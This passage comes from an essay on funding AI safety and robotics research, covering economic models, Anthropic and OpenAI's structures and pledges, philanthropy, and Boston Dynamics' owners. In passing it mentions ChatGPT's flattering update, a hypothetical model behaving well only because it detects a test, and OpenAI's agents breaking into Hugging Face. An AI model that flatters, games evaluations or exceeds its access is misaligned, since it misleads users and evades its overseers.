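H(2) − c > θ × H(1)

With the numbers above, this holds when θ is below about 83%, so companies can keep doing private research even when much of the knowledge leaks. But the more it leaks, the more confident each company must be that the other will also do research. If non-contributors can use none of the value, a company will do research when it thinks the other is at least 44% likely to do so. If they can use half, the threshold rises to 67%.

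The model also explains why rivals share information. Kealey and Ricketts cited a survey in which 10 of 11 American steel companies regularly exchanged technical secrets with competitors. The British industrialist Gerard Muntz said in 1909 that a manufacturer who shared a secret would almost certainly "learn a dozen things in exchange for the one given away". Kealey and Ricketts concluded that the hope of copying others is what motivates companies to do research.

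Kealey and Ricketts did not claim that their model proves markets fund the ideal amount of research. In the model, some scientists stay out of a field because their own earnings would not cover their costs, even though their work would have helped others. A subsidy could in principle bring them in, but the right amount would be hard to calculate, and scientists already in the field would have a reason to lobby for too much because each of them gains when the field grows. A new field may also need outside money to reach critical mass, and Kealey and Ricketts acknowledged that aristocrats or governments helped found many early scientific academies. They also accepted that markets will neglect some subjects, such as rare diseases, and that somebody other than the tobacco industry should study tobacco.

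The tobacco example is close to the problem of AI safety. In the model, companies do research because they can eventually sell something based on it, and only the benefits to researchers and their employers count. A pedestrian who is not hit by a robot benefits from safety research without understanding or contributing to it. Tacit knowledge may keep rival companies from free riding, but it gives a company no reason to count the pedestrian's benefit. Copying may also be cheaper in AI than in 1970s manufacturing, since researchers often publish working code.

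Kealey's supporters also question how much industry gains from public research. Cato Institute's *End Government Science Funding* cites economist Edwin Mansfield's survey of 76 American technology companies as evidence that university research matters for only about 3% of sales. But a small share of sales can be a large return if the research cost little. Mansfield's *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation* (1991) used the same survey to make a rough estimate that academic research returns 28% a year to society. Marginal Revolution's *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024) offers a newer argument in support of Kealey, that public science may have made companies less innovative by drawing research away from them.

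### Safety as product quality

Even if companies ignore benefits to outsiders, they may still do the necessary research in order to make better products. The best example in AI is training from human feedback. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, two leading AI companies, published a way to train a system by repeatedly asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They presented it partly as safety research, because a programmer who writes down a goal for a machine may write down the wrong one. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, without anyone writing a formula for a good one.

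OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Research on making AI do what people want became part of a very successful product when OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. ChatGPT was trained with a similar method, which helped it follow instructions instead of just continuing the text.

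Customers can reward safety through what they buy. A bank will not pay for an AI agent that sends money to the wrong account, and families will not buy a household robot that falls on children. Waymo, the driverless car company, promotes its service partly on its crash record. Insurers can also fund research, because they save money when there are fewer accidents. American car insurers have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety since 1959, and its crash tests help buyers compare cars.

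Courts and tribunals also add some pressure. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about its bereavement discount. The sum was trivial, but a company with millions of customers has reason to worry about the precedent.

The argument's weakness is that buyers reward only the safety they notice and care about. A hospital will soon notice if a model recommends the wrong doses, but it probably won't notice whether the same model would help a stranger make a biological weapon. Nor would the hospital get better service if the model refused. A company might still prevent this to protect its reputation or avoid new laws, but customers give it little financial reason to.

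Customers can also reward the wrong thing. In April 2025, users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had begun using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that this may have contributed to the problem. The market did correct this mistake, but only after users saw the flattery. If a model had behaved well because it had detected a test, users could not have seen that, and they would have had nothing to complain about until the model did some harm.

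Legal claims are also limited by what a company is worth. If a company worth $1 billion causes $50 billion of damage, its owners can lose only $1 billion, so they have too little reason to prevent the rest. Insurance helps only if insurers can cover such a loss, which Anthropic's warning to investors puts in doubt. Stronger liability laws could make companies bear more of the cost of ordinary accidents, but could not make a bankrupt company pay more than it has.

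### Patient investors

Investors have paid for AI laboratories that had no immediate plans to sell anything. This is evidence against the argument about delay, which depends on companies and their owners being impatient. For example, Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024. Its only stated goal is to build a safe AI that is far more capable than people.

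SSI raised $1 billion within a few months and another $2 billion in 2025. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that Nvidia made a "substantial" investment in July 2026, when SSI was valued at $32 billion and had no product or revenue. According to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), a Chinese report based on the international press and the data firm PitchBook, SSI had raised $7 billion before this deal, and Nvidia was investing $5 billion. That would bring the total to about $12 billion, three times what American businesses would have spent on basic AI research in 2023 if AI followed the average for all industries.

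Investors can make money before a company has a product by selling their shares. SSI's valuation rose from $5 billion in September 2024 to $32 billion in 2025, so an early investor who found a buyer could have sold for roughly six times the original price. In principle, a series of investors can fund research that takes decades even if each holds shares for only a few years. This answers part of the case for public funding. At a discount rate of 3%, the $100 million example project that an impatient company rejected would be worth doing even with a twenty-year wait, because the company's share of the returns would be worth $133 million today.

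SSI does not publish a breakdown of its spending, so it is hard to tell how much goes to basic research. With nothing to sell, the company presumably spends most of its budget on research and development. SSI said that Nvidia's investment would increase its computing power tenfold within a year because "our research is worth scaling". Using more computers to build a larger model from ideas that already work is closer to development than to basic research. Nvidia also had reasons to invest beyond a financial return, since SSI will use its chips and help it improve future ones.

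The public has learned little from the money so far. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026) noted in August that SSI had published no research in two years. If its scientists had found a better way to make AI safe, other companies could not have used it. SSI also fits poorly with the contribution-good model, which predicts that secretive researchers will lose access to other people's knowledge. Its founders brought tacit knowledge from the leading companies where they had worked, although that advantage may fade.

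SSI's investors have not yet shown that they would wait very long. By August 2026, little more than two years after its founding, the company was reportedly about to release its first model. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) described the expected product as a language model. Two years is well within the roughly six years that even the impatient company in the earlier example was willing to wait.

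Humanoid robots require more patience from investors, because companies must solve problems of balance, touch and manufacturing before they can sell many machines. Investors have funded this work too. Figure, a Californian company, announced in September 2025 that it had raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion. Apptronik, which grew out of a laboratory at the University of Texas, announced in February 2026 that its latest funding round had reached more than $935 million. Neither said how much would go to research. Figure planned to spend the money on putting robots into homes and workplaces, computers for training them and data collection, while Apptronik's plans included increasing production. Some of this spending will improve safety, since a robot that falls often is hard to sell, but most of it appears to be for development rather than research.

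Investors can also lose enthusiasm quickly. Venture capital investment in the United States fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003, after internet shares collapsed. A project that depends on selling shares to the next investor may then run out of money, however good its science is. Venture funds also usually have to return their investors' money after about ten years, so it is hard for them to hold a company through a long downturn.

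Harm to outsiders would remain a problem even if investors had unlimited patience. The five AI companies in the earlier example would lose money on a $300 million detection method at any discount rate. Investors who cared only about profit would agree with the decision to reject it, because share prices reflect what a company can earn, which doesn't include the harm the public avoids.

### What this view predicts

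If private money is enough, valuable work should seldom end when a company closes a research project. Another company should buy the project, or its researchers should find new investors and continue. Some closures would be a good sign, since they free scientists and computers for more promising work. A project that no private funder revived, and that later proved valuable, would count against this view, especially if a government had to restart it.

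Safety teams inside AI companies should generally survive, and their budgets should grow as the companies sell more and have more to lose from an accident. A company might still break up a team and move its members into product groups, so losing the team's name would prove little. If researchers stopped the work altogether or lost their computing power while the company's revenue was rising, that would be stronger evidence.

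Companies can be expected to study dangers to outsiders as well as failures that annoy customers, because lawsuits, insurance premiums and damaged reputations would make both expensive. If they mostly study problems that users can see, such as false answers and rude replies, concern for product quality explains their research better than a general concern for safety does.

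## The case for donors and mission-bound companies

Some people accept that profit-seeking companies leave valuable research undone, but doubt that the state has to pay for it. They would instead change who owns the companies or who funds the research.

Even a slight concern for the public can change what a company is willing to fund. Take the method for detecting dangerous behaviour that would cost $120 million, earn each AI company $50 million and spare the public $2 billion of harm. Let *w* be the value a company puts on a dollar of benefit to the public, compared with a dollar of its own profit. One company will pay for the method alone if

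$50 million + w × $2 billion ≥ $120 million

A company that cares only about profit has a *w* of zero and won't fund the method, but a company with a *w* of 3.5 cents on the dollar will. If the method cost $300 million, all five companies together would reject it, but one company with a *w* of 12.5 cents would still fund it. A donor who counted the public's benefit in full would fund the method at either cost.

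Keeping *w* above zero is hard when the company needs billions of dollars from investors who want a return. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to do it through their legal structures.

### OpenAI's three legal forms

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders argued that a laboratory with no need to earn a return could concentrate on benefiting humanity, and they encouraged its researchers to publish. Backers including Elon Musk and Sam Altman pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations.

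Donations to OpenAI were too small to pay for the computers that larger models required. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later. The cap did little to reduce everyday commercial pressure, because until investors reached it, they gained from each extra dollar of profit as they would in any other company.

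The nonprofit's control soon proved weaker in practice than in law. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, by then chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to put its mission first, but the company could not run without its employees and its main investor.

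In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation and removed the caps. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The foundation said it would commit $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience" (protection against the risks of AI).

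The nonprofit now has far more to give away than its founders raised, but most of its wealth is in shares of a company it is also supposed to restrain.

### Anthropic's trust and its argument for the frontier

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Such a company must balance its shareholders' interests with those of other people, but the law does not specify how much weight to give each. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, which excludes outsiders such as pedestrians and patients.

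Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body meant to help it achieve its public benefit mission. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026. The trust can appoint a majority of the board, according to the company's filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a company they jointly own. Each founder can stay in that jointly owned company after giving away 98% of the shares they held at the listing.

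This arrangement protects slow research from impatient shareholders, since outside investors cannot outvote the founders. It protects that research much less if the founders themselves decide it can wait.

Anthropic has also argued that safety research needs a company at the frontier. Some dangers may appear only in highly capable models, and some safety methods work only on large ones, so researchers without such models could miss the problems that matter most. Training these models costs billions of dollars, which the company can cover by selling access to them. A leading company can also show competitors and lawmakers that a precaution is practical.

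One objection is that another leading company adds a competitor to the race Armstrong and colleagues modelled, and that even a safety-minded company may cut corners to keep up. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, now shares this worry. He said in a New York Times report, reproduced in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

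Outside researchers can also do more now without building their own frontier company. They can download open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, to study or retrain them, and they can pay for access to the best commercial models. The case for working at the frontier is strongest for research that still requires unreleased models and training records, which only the developers have.

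### The listing and the pledges

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The total rose to $93.5 billion after the banks used an option to buy more shares, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Investors thus put a record sum into a company whose directors may sacrifice some profit to benefit the public.

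The listing also put a price on three sets of charitable promises.

Anthropic made its own promise a month earlier. Rao (2026) noted in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that the company was facing growing public hostility to AI at the time. It put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a subsidiary called the Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. Anthropic has not set a timetable for paying out the money.

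Anthropic employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, according to a TechCrunch estimate that Canelakes cited. The company matches these pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff, which adds about $53 billion. Most employees cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing.

The founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued these pledges at $112 billion at the offering price. They are the least certain of the three because the company's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders may also have to wait up to a year to sell. Other rich donors have had second thoughts about such promises. Fortune (2026) reported that the investor Peter Thiel has urged around a dozen signers to withdraw from the Giving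 Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to donate most of their wealth.

None of these promises reserves anything for safety research. Sataua reported that the Public Benefit Fund could support nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, including to help workers affected by AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented the founders' pledge mainly as an answer to the concentration of wealth. According to Canelakes, the company's recent gifts include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for fellowships that place early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. Those may be good causes, but none of these gifts pays for basic research into questions such as how a neural network stores information.

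### Grants for safety research

The largest grants for safety research have come from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna built. It directed more than $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported that it was on course for $2 billion in 2026.

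In July 2026 Coefficient committed $160 million to Resolution, a month-old nonprofit that works on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Berger called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). Resolution announced that $108 million is unconditional and the other $52 million depends on how well it recruits and how much computing it needs. It plans to develop mathematical theory, using AI models for part of the reasoning, and to test ideas in experiments that don't need large training runs. Resolution says that finding out why alignment is hard would also count as a result.

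This is about as close to basic research as AI safety gets. Resolution has nothing to sell, and a proof that some training method cannot guarantee honesty would be hard for any company to turn into a product. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

In November 2025, Coefficient also gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit it had helped to start. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI asked Redwood and one other group to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He has an interest in saying so, but the episode supports him, because one of the richest AI companies needed outside experts whom a donor had already funded for years.

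Companies also make grants to outsiders, though usually much smaller ones. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for retraining models. Suggested topics included safeguards that survive retraining meant to remove them, and training on a narrow task that makes a model misbehave elsewhere. Such credits can pay for a useful experiment but not a researcher's salary. They also steer people towards questions Tinker can help answer, although the company did invite other proposals.

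OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. In November 2026, OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year, or $7.5 million roughly every eighty minutes. The grant is separate from what OpenAI spends on its own safety researchers, but outsiders who want to check those researchers' work have to rely on grants like this one.

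### How much of $40 billion would reach safety research?

Far more money may be coming. In a May 2026 essay, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that donors connected with Anthropic and OpenAI would soon hold about $370 billion for charity. Berger rounded this to $400 billion in a public debate, printed in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. About half belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and most of the rest belongs to people who own Anthropic shares. If these donors gave away 10% a year, American giving would rise by $40 billion, which is about five times what the Gates Foundation, the country's largest, spends in a year, but less than a tenth of all American giving.

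Berger warned that both numbers in this calculation are uncertain. His opponent in the debate, the political theorist Rob Reich, thought 10% might be far too high, because even rich people who have publicly promised to give have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year. American law requires private foundations to pay out just 5%. Many employees will probably use *donor-advised funds*, accounts that give them the tax deduction immediately but never require them to give the money to a charity. Berger replied that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted an average of 15% to 20%, but pointed out that it can include accounts whose owners give nothing for decades.

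Neither of them estimated how much would go to safety research. The table shows the yearly amount under several assumptions, starting from $400 billion.

| Share of assets given away each year | Total giving | If 1% goes to safety research | If 5% does | If 10% does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $6 billion | $60 million | $300 million | $600 million |
| 5% | $20 billion | $200 million | $1 billion | $2 billion |
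| 10% | $40 billion | $400 million | $2 billion | $4 billion |

The largest figure would match the rough estimate of what American businesses spent on basic AI research in 2023, and the smallest is less than half of Resolution's grant.

Coefficient's record gives some idea of the share of giving that might go to AI safety. The Redwood grant was less than 4% of its giving in 2025, and the whole Resolution grant would be 8% of its expected giving in 2026, although Resolution will probably spend the money over several years. Coefficient makes other safety grants, so its total share for safety is higher. But it took up AI safety a decade before most donors had heard of it, and the new donors will probably give a smaller share on average. Berger expects only a minority of the money to follow Coefficient's advice. Some of the money that donors count as AI safety funding will also go to policy work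 or to testing finished models, neither of which is basic research.

A few hundred million dollars a year for safety research therefore seems a more realistic expectation for the first few years than several billion. That would still be a large sum for a field in which the record grant is $160 million. The supply of people may then matter more than funding. Resolution will receive part of its grant only if it can hire, and it must compete for staff with companies that offer shares as well as salaries. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

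### When AI shares fall

Most of this money consists of shares in AI companies, whose prices swung sharply in autumn 2026. Between 6 October and 20 November, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value and the Nasdaq index lost 17.9%, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17. Five days after the debut, they fell below the offering price, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026). They recovered to a record $124.17 on 4 December, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 that morning, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.

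The charitable promises rose and fell with the price. These values follow from the number of shares in each.

| Anthropic share price | Public Benefit Fund | Fund, staff pledges and company match | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offering price, 18 November) | $70 billion | $136 billion | $112 billion |
| $87.64 (close, 23 November) | $74 billion | $144 billion | $118 billion |
| $124.17 (high, 4 December) | $105 billion | $204 billion | $168 billion |
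| $114.44 (9:47 a.m., 4 December) | $97 billion | $188 billion | $155 billion |

On the morning of 4 December, the Public Benefit Fund lost about $8 billion in value, roughly fifty times Resolution's entire grant, in at most seventeen minutes. The record price was 33 cents short of $124.50, the level at which, according to TechCrunch, the board could have added another 2% of the company to the fund.

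OpenAI's half of the projection is no more certain. The company's annualized revenue had not grown for two months and was nearly 20% below its target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Ransohoff's estimate was based on both companies listing in 2026, but by late November investors were looking ahead to a possible OpenAI listing in 2027.

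Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded that independent scrutiny of AI "is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A crash in those valuations would make it harder for AI companies to pay for their own safety teams and for start-ups to raise money. Donors would also have less to give, so they would be a poor substitute for the market when it was failing most.

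Defenders of donor funding can point out that the sums are very large compared with the need. Even if Anthropic's shares lost 90% of their offering price, the fund, the staff pledges and the match would still be worth about $13.6 billion, or 85 grants the size of Resolution's. Donors can also sell their shares once the rules allow and buy less volatile assets, or promise money in advance, as Coefficient did with the $108 million.

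A second reply is that donors would have the most to give when AI companies were growing fastest, which may be when safety research is most urgent. This holds only if share prices rise and fall with the danger. Prices can fall because borrowing becomes more expensive or sales fall short of expectations, even while the models keep improving.

Safety researchers have been through one such collapse. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was a leading backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where money does the most good and has long supported AI safety. His Future Fund had committed about $160 million by September 2022. FTX failed that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) reports that the movement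 is still dealing with the consequences. One nonprofit director told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on a single funder. Resolution nevertheless began with only one, though it hopes to find others.

### Donors with a stake in the companies

Many of the new donors would be paying people to look for faults in companies whose shares they own. If a nonprofit found that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, deceived its users in some dangerous way, Anthropic's share price might drop, which might leave less money for the nonprofit's next grant. Even if nobody ordered the researchers to keep quiet, they might choose a subject less likely to threaten their funding.

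Moskovitz and Tuna dealt with the personal side of this conflict in early 2025 by moving their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit, which their spokesman declined to name. They will not profit from a sale, but the nonprofit will, so the charitable side of the conflict remains. Coefficient also funded Redwood, which examined OpenAI's breach, while Coefficient's founders had ties to OpenAI's main rival. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and Moskovitz's public criticism suggests that owning shares has not made him a loyal supporter. There is no evidence that the connection affected Redwood's work.

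Public funding would not remove every conflict of interest, since governments also want their national AI companies to succeed. Donors could reduce their own conflicts by selling their shares early, or by letting an independent panel choose grants for research on the company they know best. The OpenAI Foundation is less free to sell because its stake helps it keep influence over OpenAI.

### A few people choose the topics

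Coefficient's size gives a small group great influence over which questions researchers study. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, in an interview that donors other than Moskovitz and herself provided more than $200 million of Coefficient's 2025 giving. The couple still provided up to four-fifths of the total. A scientist whose approach Coefficient's staff find unpromising may have few other places to apply. The magazine that hosted Berger's debate with Reich disclosed that it also receives money from Coefficient.

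Reich's objection was about democracy as much as science. He described large-scale philanthropy as private wealth turned into public influence, which taxpayers subsidise through deductions but voters cannot control. He thought it could properly fund experiments that take too long for markets or elected governments to support. In his view, the donor should then have to persuade the public to adopt whatever works.

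Berger answered that donors can help people whom both markets and elections neglect. His example was a malaria vaccine, whose beneficiaries are too poor to attract drug companies and cannot vote in the United States. AI safety research would similarly benefit people in other countries and people not yet born. He also argued that donors can back ideas before they are popular. Coefficient started funding AI safety about ten years ago, when most people found the subject strange, and a grant programme that needed majority support would probably have turned it down.

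This is a good argument for having some donors who answer to nobody, and it is stronger when there are many of them. If thousands of Anthropic employees each choose their own causes, a researcher rejected by one donor can try another, but if most of them let the same few advisers decide, the field will get more money with hardly any more variety in the research that gets funded.

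## Does slow research survive a sale? Boston Dynamics under three owners

US military contracts provided most of Boston Dynamics' funding until 2013, and the company has since belonged to Google, SoftBank and Hyundai in turn. Throughout, its engineers have worked on keeping heavy legged robots from falling over, which matters for the safety of people nearby. If private money is enough, an owner who lost patience should have found a buyer willing to continue the work. If markets underfund slow research, owners should have cut the work that was furthest from producing something they could sell, and public money should have mattered most at the start. If donors and mission-bound companies can fill the gap, at least one should have stepped in when a commercial owner left.

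### Military money

Raibert founded the company in 1992 as an offshoot of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its main early funder was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for speculative research that might help the US military. *Boston Dynamics, Inc*, an entry in a database of government contracts, lists 160 defence contracts worth $149.5 million from 2000 to 2020. Google earned $300,000 from defence work between 2000 and 2013, according to the NZ Herald.

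DARPA money paid for robots such as BigDog, a four-legged machine that carried loads over rough ground and could stay on its feet after a kick. *DARPA's Robot Dog Projects* (Katzman, 2007) describes a $10 million contract for a dog-like robot that could run fast. DARPA agreed to repay the company's costs and add a fixed fee, so the agency carried most of the financial risk if the work proved harder than expected. Such a contract works much like the insurance against failed research that Arrow argued companies cannot buy.

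In 2013 DARPA added $10 million for LS3, a robot meant to follow soldiers through rugged terrain and carry their gear. The agency wanted a more reliable version with a quiet power supply and better protection against gunfire, according to Washington Technology's *Boston Dynamics wins $10M contract to develop new walking robot* (2013).

Most of this work was applied research or development, since each contract was for a machine with a stated use, and DARPA was not trying to make robots safe for the public. But before the engineers could build any of these machines, they had to learn how a legged robot recovers from a slip or a shove, and that knowledge is equally useful for warehouse and military robots.

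### Google buys in

In 2013 Andy Rubin, who had led the development of the Android phone software, began buying robotics companies for Google. Silicon UK's *Google Acquires Robot Leader Boston Dynamics* reported seven purchases in six months before Google bought Boston Dynamics that December. Google said it would honour existing contracts with DARPA but start no new military projects.

Military funding then collapsed. The yearly totals in *Boston Dynamics, Inc* fall from $31.2 million in 2013 to minus $3.8 million in 2014, presumably because agencies cancelled more money in old commitments than they added in new ones. From 2014 to 2020 they add up to minus $4.7 million. TechCentral.ie found a single payment of $1.1 million in the first months of 2014, for work on the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster robots.

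Private money had replaced public money, the reverse of the usual crowding out. The research then depended on Google's continued interest, because Boston Dynamics had given up the customer that paid for most of its early robots.

Rubin left Google in October 2014, less than a year after it bought Boston Dynamics. He had hired 300 engineers, according to *Google, Boston Dynamics Part Ways* (Demaitre, 2016), and the robotics group, known as Replicant, had more leadership changes after he left.

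By November 2015 the group's temporary head was Jonathan Rosenberg, an adviser to Google's co-founder Larry Page (not the economist who asked why firms do basic research). According to minutes Bloomberg later obtained, Rosenberg said at a meeting that month that the group could not spend "30-plus percent of our resources on things that take ten years" and had to start covering its expenses within a few years. Raibert replied that the work in Boston was the only way to get to a product, and that his team was less "pie in the sky" than everyone thought.

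Ten years would also have been too long for the impatient company in the earlier calculation, which would wait about six. But Alphabet, Google's new parent company, made a profit of about $16 billion in 2015 and could easily have funded Boston Dynamics. Nelson had expected companies of this kind to fund basic research, but Rosenberg treated the robotics group as a start-up that had to pay its own way, which removed much of the advantage of belonging to a large company.

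In December 2015 Google moved the rest of Replicant into X, its laboratory for speculative projects. It put Boston Dynamics up for sale instead, Bloomberg reported in March 2016. SoftBank did not agree to buy the company until June 2017. In the meantime its engineers kept working, and they showed SpotMini, a small electric robot with four legs, in 2016 and Handle, which balanced on two wheels, early in 2017.

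Rosenberg's figure of ten years was about right for Atlas, the company's humanoid. Boston Dynamics unveiled a production version in January 2026, ten years and two months after the meeting. But the four-legged Spot, which grew out of SpotMini, went on general sale less than five years after the meeting.

### Why Google gave up

Google's robotics teams had trouble working together. Aaron Edsinger, Google's robotics director in San Francisco, said he had tried to develop a low-cost four-legged robot with Boston Dynamics and met "a bit of a brick wall", as Demaitre reported. Boston Dynamics later sold a four-legged robot well enough to make it a regular product, so Edsinger's idea had some commercial prospect. Better cooperation might have given Rosenberg the early revenue he wanted.

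Former employees told Reuters that Boston Dynamics struggled to find its place at Google after Rubin left, according to Fortune's *SoftBank Will Buy 2 Robotics Businesses From Google Parent Alphabet* (2017). Google's patience may have depended on him. If so, research inside a large company can be less secure than the company's finances suggest, because it depends on one executive keeping his job.

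Bad publicity is a weaker explanation. In an internal email, the Google communications director Courtney Hohne worried about press coverage that called the robots "terrifying, ready to take humans' jobs". Hohne was reacting to an Atlas video from February 2016, three months after Rosenberg's meeting and two months after Google had left Boston Dynamics out of X. The coverage may have made Google more eager to sell, but it came too late to start the process.

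Google may also have had doubts about the robots themselves. The US Marine Corps tested LS3 and turned it down because its petrol engine was too loud. Spot was quieter but could not carry enough or act independently enough to help the Marines.

The most direct evidence is for impatience, which Rosenberg gave as a reason in a private meeting, where he had no need to impress the public. But impatience cannot be the whole explanation, because Alphabet kept funding driverless cars, which were also years from making a profit. Most likely, Google was willing to wait for some projects but lost patience with this one after its champion left and its teams fell out.

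Google's reason for selling matters for policy. If its teams could not cooperate, then a sale to a better-suited owner was the market working as it should. But if Google sold because ten years was too long to wait, the research was safe only if the next owner would wait longer.

### Schaft and the DARPA Robotics Challenge

Google's other leading maker of walking robots was Schaft, a Japanese company. Its founders had left the University of Tokyo to enter the DARPA Robotics Challenge, because the university did not accept military research money.

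DARPA announced its Robotics Challenge in 2012, a year after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, where radiation had kept workers from reaching equipment they needed to operate. Robots had to perform tasks such as driving a vehicle, crossing rubble, opening doors and turning valves. DARPA bought Atlas robots from Boston Dynamics and lent them to teams that did well in a simulated round. It also paid for improvements to Gazebo, a free simulator. As a result, university researchers could study how to control a humanoid even if they could never have built one.

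Schaft won the DARPA Robotics Challenge trials in December 2013, weeks after Google bought it. Its robot scored 27 of a possible 32 points, seven more than the runner-up. The next spring, DARPA announced that Schaft would no longer take military funding and would fund itself, according to TechCentral.ie. Later in 2014, Schaft withdrew from the competition to work on a commercial product.

The finals took place in June 2015 without it. Many robots fell, some while just opening a door. A team from KAIST, a South Korean public university, won the $2 million first prize with a robot that avoided much of the walking by kneeling and rolling on wheels. Demaitre described the humanoids of the time as slow, unstable and imprecise.

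Schaft kept developing its own machine, and by 2017 it had a two-legged robot that could climb stairs and keep its balance while carrying 125 pounds, according to *Finally! Google sells Boston Dynamics to SoftBank* (Tobe, 2017). SoftBank announced that it would buy Schaft together with Boston Dynamics, but the Schaft sale fell through. Alphabet closed Schaft in November 2018.

Cases like Schaft's count against relying on private money. Nobody bought one of the world's best teams in two-legged walking, yet seven years later investors valued Figure at $39 billion. Investors in 2018 may have been too impatient, or they may have been right to wait, because better electric motors and machine learning have since made humanoids more practical. Schaft's engineers could take what they knew to other jobs, so the closure did not destroy all of the work, but a company that closes has little reason to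 publish its designs and test results.

KAIST's team, which won the finals, had a different experience. Its researchers had already founded a company, Rainbow Robotics, to sell robots based on their work. The university continued to support the research, and in December 2024 Samsung agreed to become the company's largest shareholder. One comparison proves little, but in this case a public institution supported a team until a large private investor was ready.

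### SoftBank

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, seemed a promising owner for slow research. Its chairman, Masayoshi Son, expected "smart robotics" to drive the next stage of the information revolution, and SoftBank was backing a $93 billion fund for technologies such as robotics and AI. Fortune reported that Arnis Mangolds, a robotics expert who had worked with Boston Dynamics, told Reuters that the company's technology was "not ready for prime time" and that few people would tolerate that.

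SoftBank tolerated slow research for a while. Atlas performed a backflip in November 2017, when Boston Dynamics had no plan to sell the robot. The company also moved toward commercial products. It bought a start-up whose software helped robots find and pick up boxes, and in June 2020 it put Spot on general sale for $74,500.

That December SoftBank agreed to sell 80% of the company to Hyundai. SoftBank had spent the year selling assets to reduce its debt and buy back its own shares, so it may have sold more because it needed cash than because it had lost patience with the robots.

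### Hyundai

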